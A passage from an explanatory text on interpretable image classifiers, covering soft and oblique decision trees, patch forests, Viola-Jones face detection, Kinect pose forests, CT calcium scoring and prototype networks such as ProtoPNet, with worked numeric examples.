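which lies between 0 and 1, and gives the left branch the rest. The weight that arrives at a leaf is the product of the weights along its path. The tree's output is then a weighted sum over all the leaves:

$$F(x) = \sum_{\ell} g_\ell(x) \prod_{n \in R_\ell} p_n(x) \prod_{n \in L_\ell} \big(1 - p_n(x)\big).$$

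Here $R_\ell$ contains the nodes where the path to leaf $\ell$ turns right, $L_\ell$ contains those where it turns left, and $g_\ell$ is the leaf's prediction.

Suppose a tree has three tests and four leaves, and the first test sends an image right with weight 0.8. The test on the left gives its right branch a weight of 0.3, and the test on the right gives its right branch 0.6.

| Leaf | Weight that arrives | Leaf's probability of "shoe" | Contribution |
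|---|---|---|---|
| left, left | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | 0.1 | 0.014 |
| left, right | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.030 |
| right, left | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 0.2 | 0.064 |
| right, right | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0.9 | 0.432 |

The tree outputs 0.54, but the leaf at the end of its strongest path gives 0.9. Someone who followed only that path would overestimate the model's confidence.

Bertsimas and colleagues trained soft trees of this kind and made each leaf a small classifier that uses a weighted sum of all the pixels. A tree with only 15 tests averaged 97.6% accuracy on MNIST, about the same as XGBoost. Their best results were 98.6% on MNIST, 90.6% on Fashion-MNIST, and 53.3% on CIFAR-10, where XGBoost did slightly better.

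That last result is not surprising, because the weights stay on the same pixels when the object moves. In the 5 by 5 bar images, every pixel is lit equally often in both classes, so any weighted sum of the pixels has the same average in both. No single threshold on such a sum can therefore separate the two classes.

An oblique split gives each pixel its own weight, so we can display the weights as an image. In one of the MIT trees for digits, the first split has no clear shape, only a ring of larger weights, yet it sends nearly all 0s one way and nearly all 1s the other. Splits further down have more structure.

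Hehn and Hamprecht (2017), in *End-to-end Learning of Deterministic Decision Trees*, got much clearer pictures by penalising differences between the weights of neighbouring pixels:

$$\text{penalty} = \lambda \sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j} (w_i - w_j)^2.$$

The penalty changed the weights from what looked like noise into strokes, some recognisable digits, and silhouettes of coats, trousers and sneakers, without making the trees less accurate. One test in a digit tree contains the dark outline of a 6, and images that match it go to a leaf that predicts "6". The two researchers picked the clearest examples for their main figure but also printed two whole trees. In the clothing tree, one test shows an upper-body garment that is hard to identify, even though the test separates pullovers and shirts from coats.

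They also stopped the tree from spreading each image over several leaves. During training, they multiplied the weighted sums by a gradually increasing number, which pushes every $p_n$ towards 0 or 1. The finished tree is an ordinary one in which each image follows a single path.

### Training a tree on a network's answers

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, tried to close the gap with neural networks without making the tests more complicated. They used a weighted sum at each node and fixed class probabilities at each leaf. A tree with eight levels of tests, trained on the true labels, reached at most 94.5% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 99.2% for a convolutional network.

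They then trained the tree on a mixture of the true labels and the network's predictions, a technique called distillation. A label only identifies an image as a 4. The network's prediction might be 80% for "4" and 18% for "9", which also shows that this 4 looks somewhat like a 9. The extra information helps most where examples are scarce, as they are in the lower nodes of a tree. The new tree reached 96.8% accuracy, about halfway between the first tree and the network. On records of the board game Connect Four, the same method raised accuracy from 78.6% to 80.6%.

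To keep explanations short, Frosst and Hinton based each prediction on only the leaf with the largest weight. The explanation is then eight pictures, each showing the weights of one test on the path to that leaf. Averaging over all 256 leaves was marginally more accurate, but every prediction then depended on all 255 tests.

For Connect Four, this can be quite informative. The first test separates games with pieces on the edges of the board from games with pieces in the centre, which is a useful distinction for a player. But a square on the board has a fixed meaning, like an entry in a table. For digits, the reader gets eight blurry templates and has to work out what they have in common. The two researchers argue that readers can engage with each decision directly, but they support this with pictures of the tests rather than a study of readers.

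The tree is inherently interpretable only if it makes the decisions itself. It wouldn't be a faithful post-hoc explanation of the network, because their accuracies differ by 2.45 points, which means the two models disagree on at least 245 of the 10,000 test digits.

### Sums over patches

A test can also use only the sum of neighbouring pixels. In *Random Projection Forests* (Tomita, Browne and colleagues, 2015), each node draws random rectangles, adds up the brightness inside each one, and splits on the most useful total.

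On the 5 by 5 bar images, patch totals are a large improvement over single pixels. If the patch is one whole column, a vertical bar in that column gives a total of 3, while a horizontal bar gives at most 1. The test "is the total at least 2?" therefore picks out only the five vertical bars in that column. Greedy software can find this test because its gain is 1/18, whereas every single pixel had a gain of zero. Five such tests, one for each column, solve the whole problem, compared with 15 rules about pairs of pixels. A 28 by 28 image needs 28 tests, compared with 392 rules.

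Tomita and colleagues tested whether any improvement came from summing neighbouring pixels or just from summing several pixels. They made artificial images of horizontal or vertical lines with random sizes and spacing, so that rotating one class by 90 degrees gives the other. One forest summed the pixels in patches, while a control forest summed equally many pixels taken from anywhere in the image. The patch forest made far fewer errors than the control, so the benefit came from adjacency. The patch forest also did better than an ordinary random forest. The researchers describe the task as a rudimentary toy problem.

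Perry, Li and colleagues (2019) developed the method further in *Manifold Oblique Random Forests* and tested it with forests of 500 trees. In one task, each input was a circle of 100 points with two separate runs of ones. The runs had lengths 5 and 5 in one class and 4 and 6 in the other. Every input had ten ones, and a run could start anywhere, so no single point helped identify the class. But a patch of six neighbouring points could be all ones only in the second class. Most standard methods stayed at chance level, while the patch forest and a convolutional network did well. The patch forest also needed smaller trees than the other forests in each of the first three simulations.

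On MNIST, the patch forest beat every method in the comparison except the convolutional network, and its advantage was clearest when there were few training images. Perry and colleagues then trained three kinds of forest on 100 images of a 3 and 100 of a 5, and counted how often the trees' tests used each pixel. The patch forest gave a smooth map that largely ignored the background. A forest that summed scattered pixels gave some importance to background pixels because its sums included them by chance alongside useful ones.

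A patch is probably the most readable of the richer tests. It is defined by five numbers, four for the edges of the rectangle and one for the threshold, and a person can check a condition like "IF there is a lot of ink in this box" by looking. But the experiments used whole forests, so it's unclear how well one readable tree of patches would do. The patches also stay in place, so, as Perry and colleagues acknowledge, the pattern must either appear in the same position every time or appear in enough positions in the training data.

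### A small convolution at every node

Bertsimas and colleagues put a small convolutional layer inside each test. Each node applies its own filter to the image and keeps only the largest value in each 2 by 2 block of the result. It then uses a weighted sum of these values to set the weights of the two branches.

The best of these trees scored 98.9% on MNIST, 92.2% on Fashion-MNIST, 97.0% on Celeb-A and 68.6% on CIFAR-10, beating XGBoost on all four datasets. On CIFAR-10 it scored about 15 points higher than trees that test weighted sums, and the gain didn't come from using more weights per node. With a 3 by 3 filter, for example, one of its nodes would have about 285 weights on a CIFAR-10 image, while a weighted sum of all the colour values has 3,073.

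Still, 68.6% is below the 74.8% of the plain six-layer network, partly because every node starts again from the pixels. In a deep network, later layers can combine edges into corners and corners into ears, but a node with one convolutional layer can only detect edges. The final sum also has a separate weight for each position, so although the filter can find the same edge anywhere, the node has to learn for each position how that edge should affect its decision. The researchers describe an alternative that simply adds up the filter's outputs, as in the bar example, which would remove this dependence on position.

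Another reason they suggest is that ten classes are too many. When they trained separate trees to tell each class from the rest, the trees' AUC ranged from 84.8% (cat) to 95.9% (ship). AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random image of the class above a random image of something else. Ranking two images is much easier than choosing among ten labels, so these scores aren't comparable with the ten-class scores, and the evidence is weaker than it looks.

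To see what a node had learned, the researchers used gradient descent to create one image that maximised its output and another that minimised it. In a tree for CIFAR-10, one node separated blue backgrounds from blue objects. The researchers think this helps to tell animals from vehicles, because many cats and dogs in the dataset appear against blue backgrounds, while blue objects tend to be cars or trucks. A person can understand that rule and see that it will fail for a dog on a red sofa. Many other nodes also tested colours, and the researchers say the trees struggled to learn shapes and patterns.

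The weights that nodes give to each position in a Celeb-A image can be shown as a picture. One node's test put its largest weights on the eyes and the area between them, and sent 83% of women but only 30% of men to the right branch. The six tests shown were chosen from 31 because their weights had meaningful shapes. Like a saliency map, even a clear picture of this kind doesn't show what about the eyes matters.

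The soft branches make predictions even harder to follow. The team counted the leaves needed to account for half of a prediction's weight, with and without a training penalty meant to concentrate that weight.

| Leaves in the tree | Leaves a reader may look at | Images for which these hold half the weight, without penalty | With penalty | Accuracy without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
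| 16 | 5 | 10% | 85% | 58.6% | 60.6% |
| 64 | 15 | 7% | 86% | 65.5% | 65.8% |
| 256 | 50 | 44% | 83% | 67.5% | 66.1% |

The penalty clearly helped the two smaller trees, where it improved the results in both columns. But a person who has to look at 50 leaves to explain half of an answer isn't following a path through a tree in the usual sense.

Hehn and Hamprecht took the opposite approach, with a tree of only ten leaves and hard branches in which each test was a small neural network with two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. The tree reached 98.2% on MNIST. When it gets a digit wrong, it is easy to find the test that sent the image the wrong way, but working out why the test did so is as hard as for any other neural network.

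### Did accuracy cost readability?

The sizes of the models can be calculated from their descriptions. For MNIST, a weighted sum has 784 weights and a constant, and a leaf that is itself a classifier has ten such sums.

| Model | Accuracy on MNIST | Numbers in one test | Numbers behind one prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CART | 86.0% | 2 | 2 for each test on the path |
| Frosst and Hinton, eight levels, distilled | 96.8% | 785 | 6,290 |
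| Bertsimas and colleagues, weighted sums, four levels | 97.6% | 785 | 137,375 |
| Hehn and Hamprecht, a network in each test | 98.2% | 5,435 | up to 48,925 |

Nobody can simulate the last three by hand. At five seconds per multiplication, one weighted sum over all the pixels takes more than an hour. Going from four to ten levels of weighted sums multiplies the count by 64, to 8.8 million, but adds only 0.7 points of accuracy.

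People can look at weights as a picture instead of reading them one by one, so a smooth, clear silhouette of a pair of trousers is arguably one thing to understand, not 785. Smoothing therefore seems to offer the best tradeoff among these methods, since it didn't reduce accuracy. Viewing the weights as a picture doesn't help when they show only rings and noise, or when the leaves are themselves classifiers. Growing a tree only where its errors are largest also helps a little. On Fashion-MNIST, Bertsimas and colleagues found that a tree of weighted sums grown this way, with fewer than 200 leaves, beat a full tree with 1,024.

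So most of the accuracy, though not all of it, required making the trees less readable. On centred digits and clothes, the less readable trees at least came close to a neural network's results. On CIFAR-10, the results did not justify the loss of readability. A ten-level convolutional tree has about 31 million weights in its leaves and still misclassifies nearly a third of the photographs.

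## When do rules on images work?

Rules on images work when the number they test means the same thing in every image. In a CT scan, for example, a pixel value measures density, so doctors can use a fixed threshold to find calcium in the arteries of the heart. The brightness of a pixel in an ordinary photograph has no such fixed meaning, but people can design features that do, such as how much darker the eyes are than the cheeks. Simple tests on features like these were enough to detect faces and track people's bodies in real time.

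### Pixels that measure something

CT scanners report each pixel in Hounsfield units (HU), a scale on which water is 0 and air is −1,000. Calcium is much denser than the muscle and blood around it, so it stands out. In 1990, the cardiologist Arthur Agatston and his colleagues turned this into a score that, according to the review *Coronary Artery Calcium Score*, is still the standard method. It has four steps:

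1. Mark every pixel of at least 130 HU that lies over a coronary artery.
2. Group the marked pixels that touch, and discard any group smaller than 1 mm². An area of 1 mm² covers at least two pixels, so this removes single bright pixels, which are noise.
3. Give each group a weight based on its highest value: 1 for 130–199 HU, 2 for 200–299, 3 for 300–399, and 4 for 400 or more.
4. Multiply each group's area by its weight and add up the results.

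Here is an invented piece of a scan in which each pixel covers 0.5 mm²:

```
  40   35   50   45   40   38
  42  150  210   48   41   36
  39  180  320   44   45  160
  37   41   46   43   39   40
  45  420  410   38   42   44
  40  390   47   41   36   39
```

| Group | Area | Highest value | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150, 210, 180, 320 | 2 mm² | 320 HU | 3 | 6 |
| 160 | 0.5 mm² | 160 HU | – | discarded |
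| 420, 410, 390 | 1.5 mm² | 420 HU | 4 | 6 |

The total is 12, and anyone with the scan can check it. *Cardiac CT in the Era of Precision Cardiology* describes the score as an independent predictor of heart attacks and other cardiovascular events. Once a hospital has calculated the score, it can add it to a table with age and blood pressure, where an ordinary decision tree can use it.

The method is crude in places. If the brightest pixel in the first group were 299 HU instead of 320, the group's score would drop from 6 to 4. *Coronary artery calcium quantification technique using dual energy material decomposition* describes a more accurate method that estimates the calcium's mass, but also reports that Agatston's score is the most widely used in clinical practice.

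The threshold also depends on the scanner's settings. The 130 HU threshold is for an X-ray tube voltage of 120 kilovolts. Lower voltages raise calcium's HU values, so *Optimization of HU threshold for coronary artery calcium scans* uses different thresholds for scans at 100 and 80 kilovolts.

More importantly, the threshold doesn't find the arteries. Bone is also above 130 HU, so the rule would count the ribs and spine unless someone restricted it to the arteries. In *Developing a calibration method to utilize low‐dose chest CT*, a technologist with eight years of experience recognised the calcified areas and outlined them by hand, and the rule was used only to measure the calcium.

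Satellite images are similar. Each pixel has several values, one for each band of wavelengths, and after calibration each value is the share of light that the ground reflects in that band. Different materials reflect different bands. Snow and clouds are both bright in visible light, but snow is dark in shortwave infrared. Living leaves absorb red light and strongly reflect near-infrared, so a common test for vegetation compares the two:

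$$\text{vegetation index} = \frac{\text{near-infrared} - \text{red}}{\text{near-infrared} + \text{red}}.$$

Halving both values leaves the index unchanged, so it is less sensitive to shade than either band is by itself. The following values are invented but typical in their pattern:

| Surface | Green | Red | Near-infrared | Shortwave infrared | Vegetation index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.10 | −0.03 |
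| Cloud | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Forest | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.82 |
| Bare soil | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.16 |

A short rule list classifies all four:

- IF green is above 0.4 AND shortwave infrared is below 0.2, THEN snow
- ELSE IF green is above 0.4, THEN cloud
- ELSE IF the vegetation index is above 0.5, THEN vegetation
- ELSE other ground

These rules work on single pixels because they identify the material at a point. They can't distinguish a football pitch from a pasture, because both are grass and differ only in shape. A white roof might also pass the test for cloud.

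### A face detector made of one-threshold rules

For ordinary photographs, someone has to create the meaningful features first. *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) did this for faces. Its detector decides whether a window of 24 by 24 pixels contains a face. Each feature is a difference between the total brightness of neighbouring rectangles, usually two of the same size, side by side or one above the other, but sometimes three or four. A window has 576 pixels but more than 180,000 such features.

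To calculate them quickly, the software first makes a table in which each entry is the sum of all the pixels above and to the left. The sum over any rectangle then takes four entries:

$$\text{sum} = \text{bottom right} - \text{top right} - \text{bottom left} + \text{top left}.$$

A large rectangle takes no longer than a small one.

A rule compares one feature with one threshold, so it is a decision tree with a single test. The first rule the software chose tests whether the eye region is darker than the upper cheeks. The second tests whether the eyes are darker than the bridge of the nose. Both rules are easy to understand, but no single rule is very accurate. The early ones were wrong on 10–30% of the training examples.

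The software combines many of them with AdaBoost, a form of boosting. All the training examples start with a weight, and the software picks the rule with the lowest weighted error ε. It then multiplies the weight of every example that the rule got right by

$$\beta = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

and searches again. After this step, the examples that the rule got wrong have exactly half of the total weight. The same rule would now be no better than guessing, so the software has to find one that helps with the earlier mistakes. In the finished classifier, each rule has a vote of log(1/β), and the answer is "face" if the rules in favour have at least half of the total vote. A rule with an error of 10% gets a vote of 2.2, while one with an error of 40% gets only 0.4.

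A classifier with 200 features found 95% of faces and wrongly accepted one in 14,084 windows without faces. That error rate was too high for practical use because a photograph contains a huge number of windows. Adding features would have reduced the errors but made the detector slower.

Viola and Jones therefore arranged 38 classifiers in a cascade. A window has to pass all of them to count as a face, and the first failure ends the calculation. In form, this is a rule list:

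- IF classifier 1 rejects the window, THEN not a face
- ELSE IF classifier 2 rejects it, THEN not a face
- (and so on up to classifier 38)
- ELSE face

Each classifier must reject very few real faces. If each wrongly rejected 1%, independently of the others, only 68% of faces would get through all 38. So Viola and Jones lowered the thresholds until nearly every face passed. One classifier with two features could accept every face in a validation set while rejecting 60% of windows without faces. The cascade had 6,061 features, but it computed only ten per window on average, because the first two classifiers rejected most windows. It processed a 384 by 288 image in about 0.07 seconds on a 700 MHz computer.

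The detector slides its window across the image and repeats the search with larger windows to find larger faces. The test images contained 507 faces and about 75 million windows. The table compares the cascade with an earlier detector based on neural networks.

| False detections allowed | Cascade | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76.1% of faces found | 83.2% |
| 31 | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| 95 | 92.9% | 89.2% |
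| 167 | 93.9% | 90.1% |

The cascade did better except at the strictest setting, and it was about 15 times faster.

### Why the rectangles keep their meaning

The rule about eyes and cheeks works only if the eyes are in a predictable place. Viola and Jones trained the detector on 4,916 upright, front-facing faces, all scaled and aligned to the same 24 by 24 grid, so when the window is over a face, the eyes are always in roughly the same place. The detector finds faces anywhere in the photograph by sliding the window across it, just as a convolutional filter does, and finds faces at different distances by using windows of different sizes.

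The software also adjusts for light by dividing the difference in brightness between two rectangles by the standard deviation of the window's pixels (their typical distance from the average). Halving the light halves both numbers, so their ratio stays the same. The detector doesn't adjust for a head turned to one side, and Viola and Jones claimed success only for upright, frontal faces.

The photographs in CIFAR-10 aren't aligned this way. In *To Boost or not to Boost*, Rambhatla, Jones and Chellappa (2021) trained decision trees on them using 2,912 rectangle filters for each of the three colour channels. They compared boosted sets of up to 20 trees, each with 64 leaves, with single trees that had the same total number of leaves. The boosted trees were significantly more accurate on test images. As the single trees grew, they kept improving on the training images but got worse on the test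 images. Boosting doesn't solve the problem of position, because each filter measures the same place in every photograph.

### Body parts from depth

Microsoft's Kinect was a games accessory with a camera that measured the distance to each point in front of it. *Real-Time Human Pose Recognition in Parts from Single Depth Images* (Shotton, Fitzgibbon and colleagues, 2011) describes how the Kinect found players' joints with a random forest. The forest assigns each pixel on a person to one of 31 body parts, such as the left elbow, and the software combines the pixels of each part to estimate where the joints are.

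Depth pixels are calibrated, but a distance of 2 metres says nothing about whether the pixel is on a hand or a knee. The tests therefore compare the depths at two points near the pixel x:

$$f(x) = d\!\left(x + \frac{u}{d(x)}\right) - d\!\left(x + \frac{v}{d(x)}\right).$$

Here d is the depth at a point, and u and v are two offsets that the software chooses during training. Dividing the offsets by d(x) lets them reach the same part of the body at any distance. A person looks half as tall at twice the distance, so the offsets must be half as many pixels long.

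For example, let v be zero and let u point upwards with a length of 120. The software gives the background a large constant depth, say 10 metres.

| Pixel | Distance | Where the test looks | Depth there | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the head | 2 m | 60 pixels up | 10 m | 8 |
| Chest | 2 m | 60 pixels up | 2 m | 0 |
| Top of the head | 4 m | 30 pixels up | 10 m | 6 |
| Chest | 4 m | 30 pixels up | 4 m | 0 |

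The test "is the feature above 3?" separates head from chest at both distances. It amounts to checking whether the person's body ends just above this point.

An experiment with silhouettes suggests that this scaling improves accuracy. Shotton and colleagues removed the depth information within the body and scored how well the forest located joints in the flat image, from 0 to 1. The forest scored 0.539 when the offsets could adjust to the person's average distance and 0.465 when they couldn't.

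The formula accounts for position and distance but not pose or body shape, so the forest had to learn those from examples. The researchers recorded people dancing, kicking and running, selected 100,000 distinct poses, and used computer graphics to apply them to 15 body models. With 15,000 training images, the trees began to overfit at a depth of about 17 tests, but using 900,000 images prevented this. On real images, the forest scored 0.914 for finding the head, shoulders, elbows and hands to within 10 centimetres. The system ran at 200 frames per second on the graphics chip of an Xbox 360.

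### Can anyone still read these models?

The face detector's early rejections are easier to explain than its detections. If the first classifier rejects a window, a single test fully explains why, and a rejection by the second classifier depends on ten weighted votes. But when the detector finds a face, the explanation includes all 38 classifiers and 6,061 features. Rules that the software chose late in training had error rates of 40–50%, so many were barely better than a coin toss. A person could look at each pair of rectangles and still not learn why the software chose it.

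The Kinect forest is harder to read. It has three trees with up to 20 levels of tests, so each tree can have more than a million leaves. A patient person could follow a single pixel through its tests, of which there are at most 60, but Shotton and colleagues describe each feature as "only a weak signal" by itself, and the position of an elbow depends on the results for many pixels. Meaningful features made both systems accurate and fast, but neither is simulatable because each needs too many features at once.

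### Expert systems that measured regions

Before software could learn good rules from large collections of images, researchers wrote the rules themselves. *Automatic Knowledge Acquisition for Aerial Image Interpretation* (McKeown and Harvey, 1987) cites a 1971 method that could define a nose as something above the mouth and between the eyes. That rule is correct and easy to read, but a computer can use it only after it has found the mouth and the eyes.

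Some later systems used rules about pixel values, such as "the sky has an intensity between 30 and 125 in the blue band". McKeown and Harvey objected that such rules depend heavily on the sensor and the scene. Their own system, SPAM, interpreted aerial photographs of airports and suburbs with rules about measured regions. Separate software first divided the photograph into regions. A region could be a house if it was compact and had these measurements:

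| Measurement | Allowed range |
|---|---|
| Area | 50–150 m² |
| Length of a fitted ellipse | 12–18 m |
| Width of a fitted ellipse | 10–20 m |
| Elongation score | 0–3.5 |

SPAM used camera information to convert pixels into metres, so the same rule worked for photographs at different scales. Other rules compared regions, such as one that treated a possible house and a possible road as evidence for each other if they were parallel to within 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees). If a region could be either a house or a driveway, SPAM used a stereo pair of photographs to check whether it had any height. It then grouped compatible regions into larger areas, such as a house with its driveway and lawn, and combined these into a model of the whole scene.

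A person can read each of these rules, and each measurement has a clear meaning, but the software did not find the regions reliably. On a fairly simple suburban photograph, it missed several houses, found only parts of others, and broke roads and driveways into pieces. If it splits an 80 m² house in half, each half has an area of 40 m² and fails the rule for a house, even though the rule is correct for whole houses. *Rule-Based Interpreting Of Aerial Photographs Using The Lockheed Expert System* (1986) also calculated attributes of regions before applying its rules, and it left a region unclassified if no rule fitted.

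The number of rules became a problem too. By 1993, SPAM had more than 600 rules (Harvey and Tambe, *Experiments in Knowledge Refinement for a Large Rule-Based System*). Analysing one scene took two to four hours of computing and 50,000 to 400,000 rule applications. When the result was wrong, finding the rule responsible was extremely difficult, even though each rule was readable by itself.

Harvey and Tambe tried to improve the rules about how far aircraft hangars are from other objects. An expert marked the pairs that belonged together, and software adjusted the distances to match. For hangars and access roads, the accepted range changed from 5–100 metres to 0–59 metres. In the hangar areas that SPAM assembled at Washington National Airport, the adjustment reduced the number of wrong labels from 209 to 167, but also reduced the number of correct ones from 42 to 38. The two researchers were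 surprised that the expert had helped so little. Switching the distance rules off altogether scored even better on their measure because it removed more wrong labels, so they had to judge the results partly by eye.

Harvey and Tambe concluded that the distance rules overlapped with other rules and that the best distances differed between airports. A range close to the original or tighter worked best at three of the airports, while a much wider range seemed best at Moffett Field in California. SPAM's rules were understandable because they used features with a stable meaning, such as a distance of 59 metres, but they didn't hold at every airport because the distance between roads and hangars varies. Harvey and Tambe suggested using separate models for different kinds of airport.

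## Can a model classify by comparing image parts with known examples?

A neural network can identify a bird by comparing its head and wings with those in labelled photographs, and doing so lowers the network's accuracy by only a few percentage points. The arithmetic that turns these comparisons into an answer is short enough to check by hand. The comparisons are harder to trust because they are made by an encoder, which can produce similar features for two image parts that look different to a person.

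Computer scientists call this case-based reasoning. Radiologists do something similar when they compare a suspected tumour with typical tumours from earlier scans.

### From nearest neighbours to prototypes

The simplest case-based method is the nearest-neighbour classifier. It stores every training image and gives a new image the label of the closest stored image, and that stored image is the full explanation for the prediction.

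The usual distance is the sum of the squared differences between pixels, which has the same weakness as a test on one pixel. If a vertical bar in the 5 by 5 images moves one column to the right, it shares no lit pixels with the original, so the two images differ at six pixels. A horizontal bar that crosses the original shares one pixel with it and differs at only four. The classifier would therefore pick the horizontal bar as the better match.

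Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, compared learned features instead. Their encoder reduces the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit to 40 numbers. The model stores 15 prototypes, each of which is also a list of 40 numbers, and calculates the squared distance from the new image to each one. The score for each class is a weighted sum of these distances. (With one prototype per class and a weight of −1 on its distance, the model would simply choose the nearest prototype.)

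Nobody can look at 40 numbers and see a digit, so a second network, the decoder, learns to turn such a list back into an image. The training minimises the sum of four quantities, the last three multiplied by constants:

- the classification error
- the difference between each training image and the decoder's reconstruction of it
- the average squared distance from each prototype to the nearest training image
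- the average squared distance from each training image to the nearest prototype

The third term keeps the prototypes close to real digits, so that the decoder can turn them into recognisable images. The fourth term spreads them out to cover the data. The model classified 99.22% of test digits correctly, and two similar networks without the prototype layer reached 99.23% and 99.24%.

Comparing whole images makes sense for centred digits but less so for birds, which can have a familiar head in an unfamiliar pose. The decoder also failed to produce realistic pictures when trained on natural photographs.

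### How ProtoPNet scores an image

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, solved both problems with a network called ProtoPNet, short for prototypical part network. It compares parts of images, and its prototypes come from real photographs, so it doesn't need a decoder. The version for the CUB birds has ten prototypes for each of the 200 species. It scores a photograph in five steps:

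1. The encoder turns a 224 by 224 photograph into a 7 by 7 grid. Each of the 49 cells contains a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version. A prototype is a list of the same length.
2. For each prototype, the network calculates the squared distance d² to every cell.
3. It converts each distance into a similarity score,

$$s = \log\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \varepsilon},$$

   where ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the match is perfect.

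4. It keeps only the highest of the 49 scores. The bird's head can therefore be anywhere in the frame.
5. For each class, it multiplies every prototype's score by a weight and adds up the results. The class with the highest total wins.

This invented example has four cells instead of 49, three numbers in each, and ε = 0.0001. The prototype is the head of a clay-colored sparrow, and its numbers are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4.

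| Cell | Its numbers | Squared distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.1, 0.9, 0.5 | 1.14 | 0.63 |
| Top right | 0.8, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.02 | 3.93 |
| Bottom left | 0.4, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.34 | 1.37 |
| Bottom right | 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.20 | 1.79 |

For the top right cell, the squared distance is 0.1² + 0.1² + 0² = 0.02, and the similarity is log(1.02 / 0.0201) = 3.93. This is the highest similarity among the four cells, so it is the prototype's score for the image.

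Suppose there are only two species, with two prototypes each. A prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the other.

| Prototype | Score | Adds to clay-colored sparrow | Adds to Brewer's sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clay-colored sparrow, head | 3.93 | 3.93 | 0 |
| Clay-colored sparrow, wing | 2.10 | 2.10 | 0 |
| Brewer's sparrow, head | 1.45 | 0 | 1.45 |
| Brewer's sparrow, wing | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 |
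| Total | | 6.03 | 2.65 |

To convert the totals into probabilities, the network raises e to the power of each total and divides each result by the sum of the results. The clay-colored sparrow gets e^6.03 / (e^6.03 + e^2.65), or about 97%. The two head scores resemble those in a real example from Chen and colleagues, where a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scored 3.954 for its own species' head and 1.447 for a Brewer's sparrow's.

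To show where it found a match, ProtoPNet enlarges the 7 by 7 grid of similarity scores to the size of the photograph and draws a box around the highest 5% of values. The reader sees this box next to the training photograph that supplied the prototype. ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks with the same encoders.

### How ProtoPNet learns its prototypes

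Each training photograph is labeled only with the species, not with the locations of the heads and wings. The network learns in three stages.

In the first stage, the encoder and the prototypes change together while the final weights stay fixed at 1 for a prototype's own class and −0.5 for every other class. The network minimises the classification error plus two further terms, each multiplied by a constant:

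$$\text{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \;\min_{\text{own-class prototypes } p} \;\min_{\text{cells } z} \|z - p\|^2,$$

$$\text{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \;\min_{\text{other-class prototypes } p} \;\min_{\text{cells } z} \|z - p\|^2.$$

The clustering term, Clst, is small when every training photograph has at least one cell close to a prototype of the right species. The separation term, Sep, is small when every cell is far from the prototypes of the wrong species. Together they favour parts that many photographs of one species share and other species lack.

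A prototype is still only a list of numbers. In the second stage, called projection, the software replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from any training photograph of its class, so each prototype now corresponds to a specific place in one photograph.

Replacing the prototypes could change the predictions, so Chen and colleagues proved a limit on the damage. If the prototypes move only a little, the score of the correct class falls by at most

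$$\Delta_{\max} = m' \log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big),$$

and the score of any other class rises by at most the same amount. Here m′ is the number of prototypes per class, and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how far they move. A correct prediction is safe if its lead over the second class is at least twice this limit. But the logarithm is always larger than log 2, so with ten prototypes per class the guarantee covers only predictions with a lead of about 13.9 or more. That is a large lead. In the paper's example of a red-bellied woodpecker, a head and a wing prototype scored 6.5 and 4.4. The real effect of projection is probably much smaller than the worst case, but the theorem doesn't prove that.

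The last stage refits the final weights with everything else frozen. A penalty pushes the weights of −0.5 towards zero, because Chen and colleagues didn't want explanations of the form "this is species A because it doesn't look like species B."

In the paper's examples, most prototypes matched a recognizable part of a single species. The training and test patches closest to one prototype were all heads of black-footed albatrosses, and those closest to another were all yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers. Other prototypes matched patches from many species, usually pieces of background, and the software can remove those prototypes automatically.

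### Shared prototypes and scoring sheets

ProtoPNet stores separate prototypes for every species, even when several species have nearly the same feet. A later design, ProtoPool, lets species share prototypes. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) explains that each class has several slots, and each slot begins as a mixture of all the prototypes in a common pool. Random noise during training encourages different mixtures in the slots. The noise gradually fades, and each slot is reduced to one prototype. The paper's ProtoPool for CUB needed 205 prototypes, compared with 2,000 for ProtoPNet.

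ProtoPool also subtracts the average similarity from the highest one, which favours features that appear in one place. In the example with four cells, the average is 1.93, so the score drops from 3.93 to 2.00. A prototype of plain blue sky that matched all four cells equally well would score zero.

PIP-Net is designed to give similar-looking parts similar features. During training, the software makes two altered versions of each image, for example by changing its colours, and rewards the encoder for assigning a patch to the same prototype in both. Each of the encoder's output channels acts as a prototype, so PIP-Net doesn't store prototypes as lists of numbers. At each cell, the channel values are positive and add up to 1, which pushes the cell toward belonging to a single prototype. A channel's highest value across the image measures how strongly its prototype is present, from 0 to 1.

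The final weights can't be negative, so the last step only adds points to each class's score. Suppose a red crown is worth 4 points for "woodpecker" and a barred wing 3. If their presence values are 0.95 and 0.90, the woodpecker scores 3.8 + 2.7 = 6.5. The reader has to come up with names like "red crown" by looking at example patches. In a photograph of a teapot, ideally no prototype that carries points is present. Every class then scores close to zero, and the model can abstain. ProtoPNet has no comparable zero score, because even a poor match gets a positive similarity score.

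PIP-Nets do not always abstain when shown unfamiliar images. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, trained PIP-Nets on skin lesions and bone X-rays and then showed them photographs of birds. The models treated about 65% of the birds as familiar kinds of input and never abstained.

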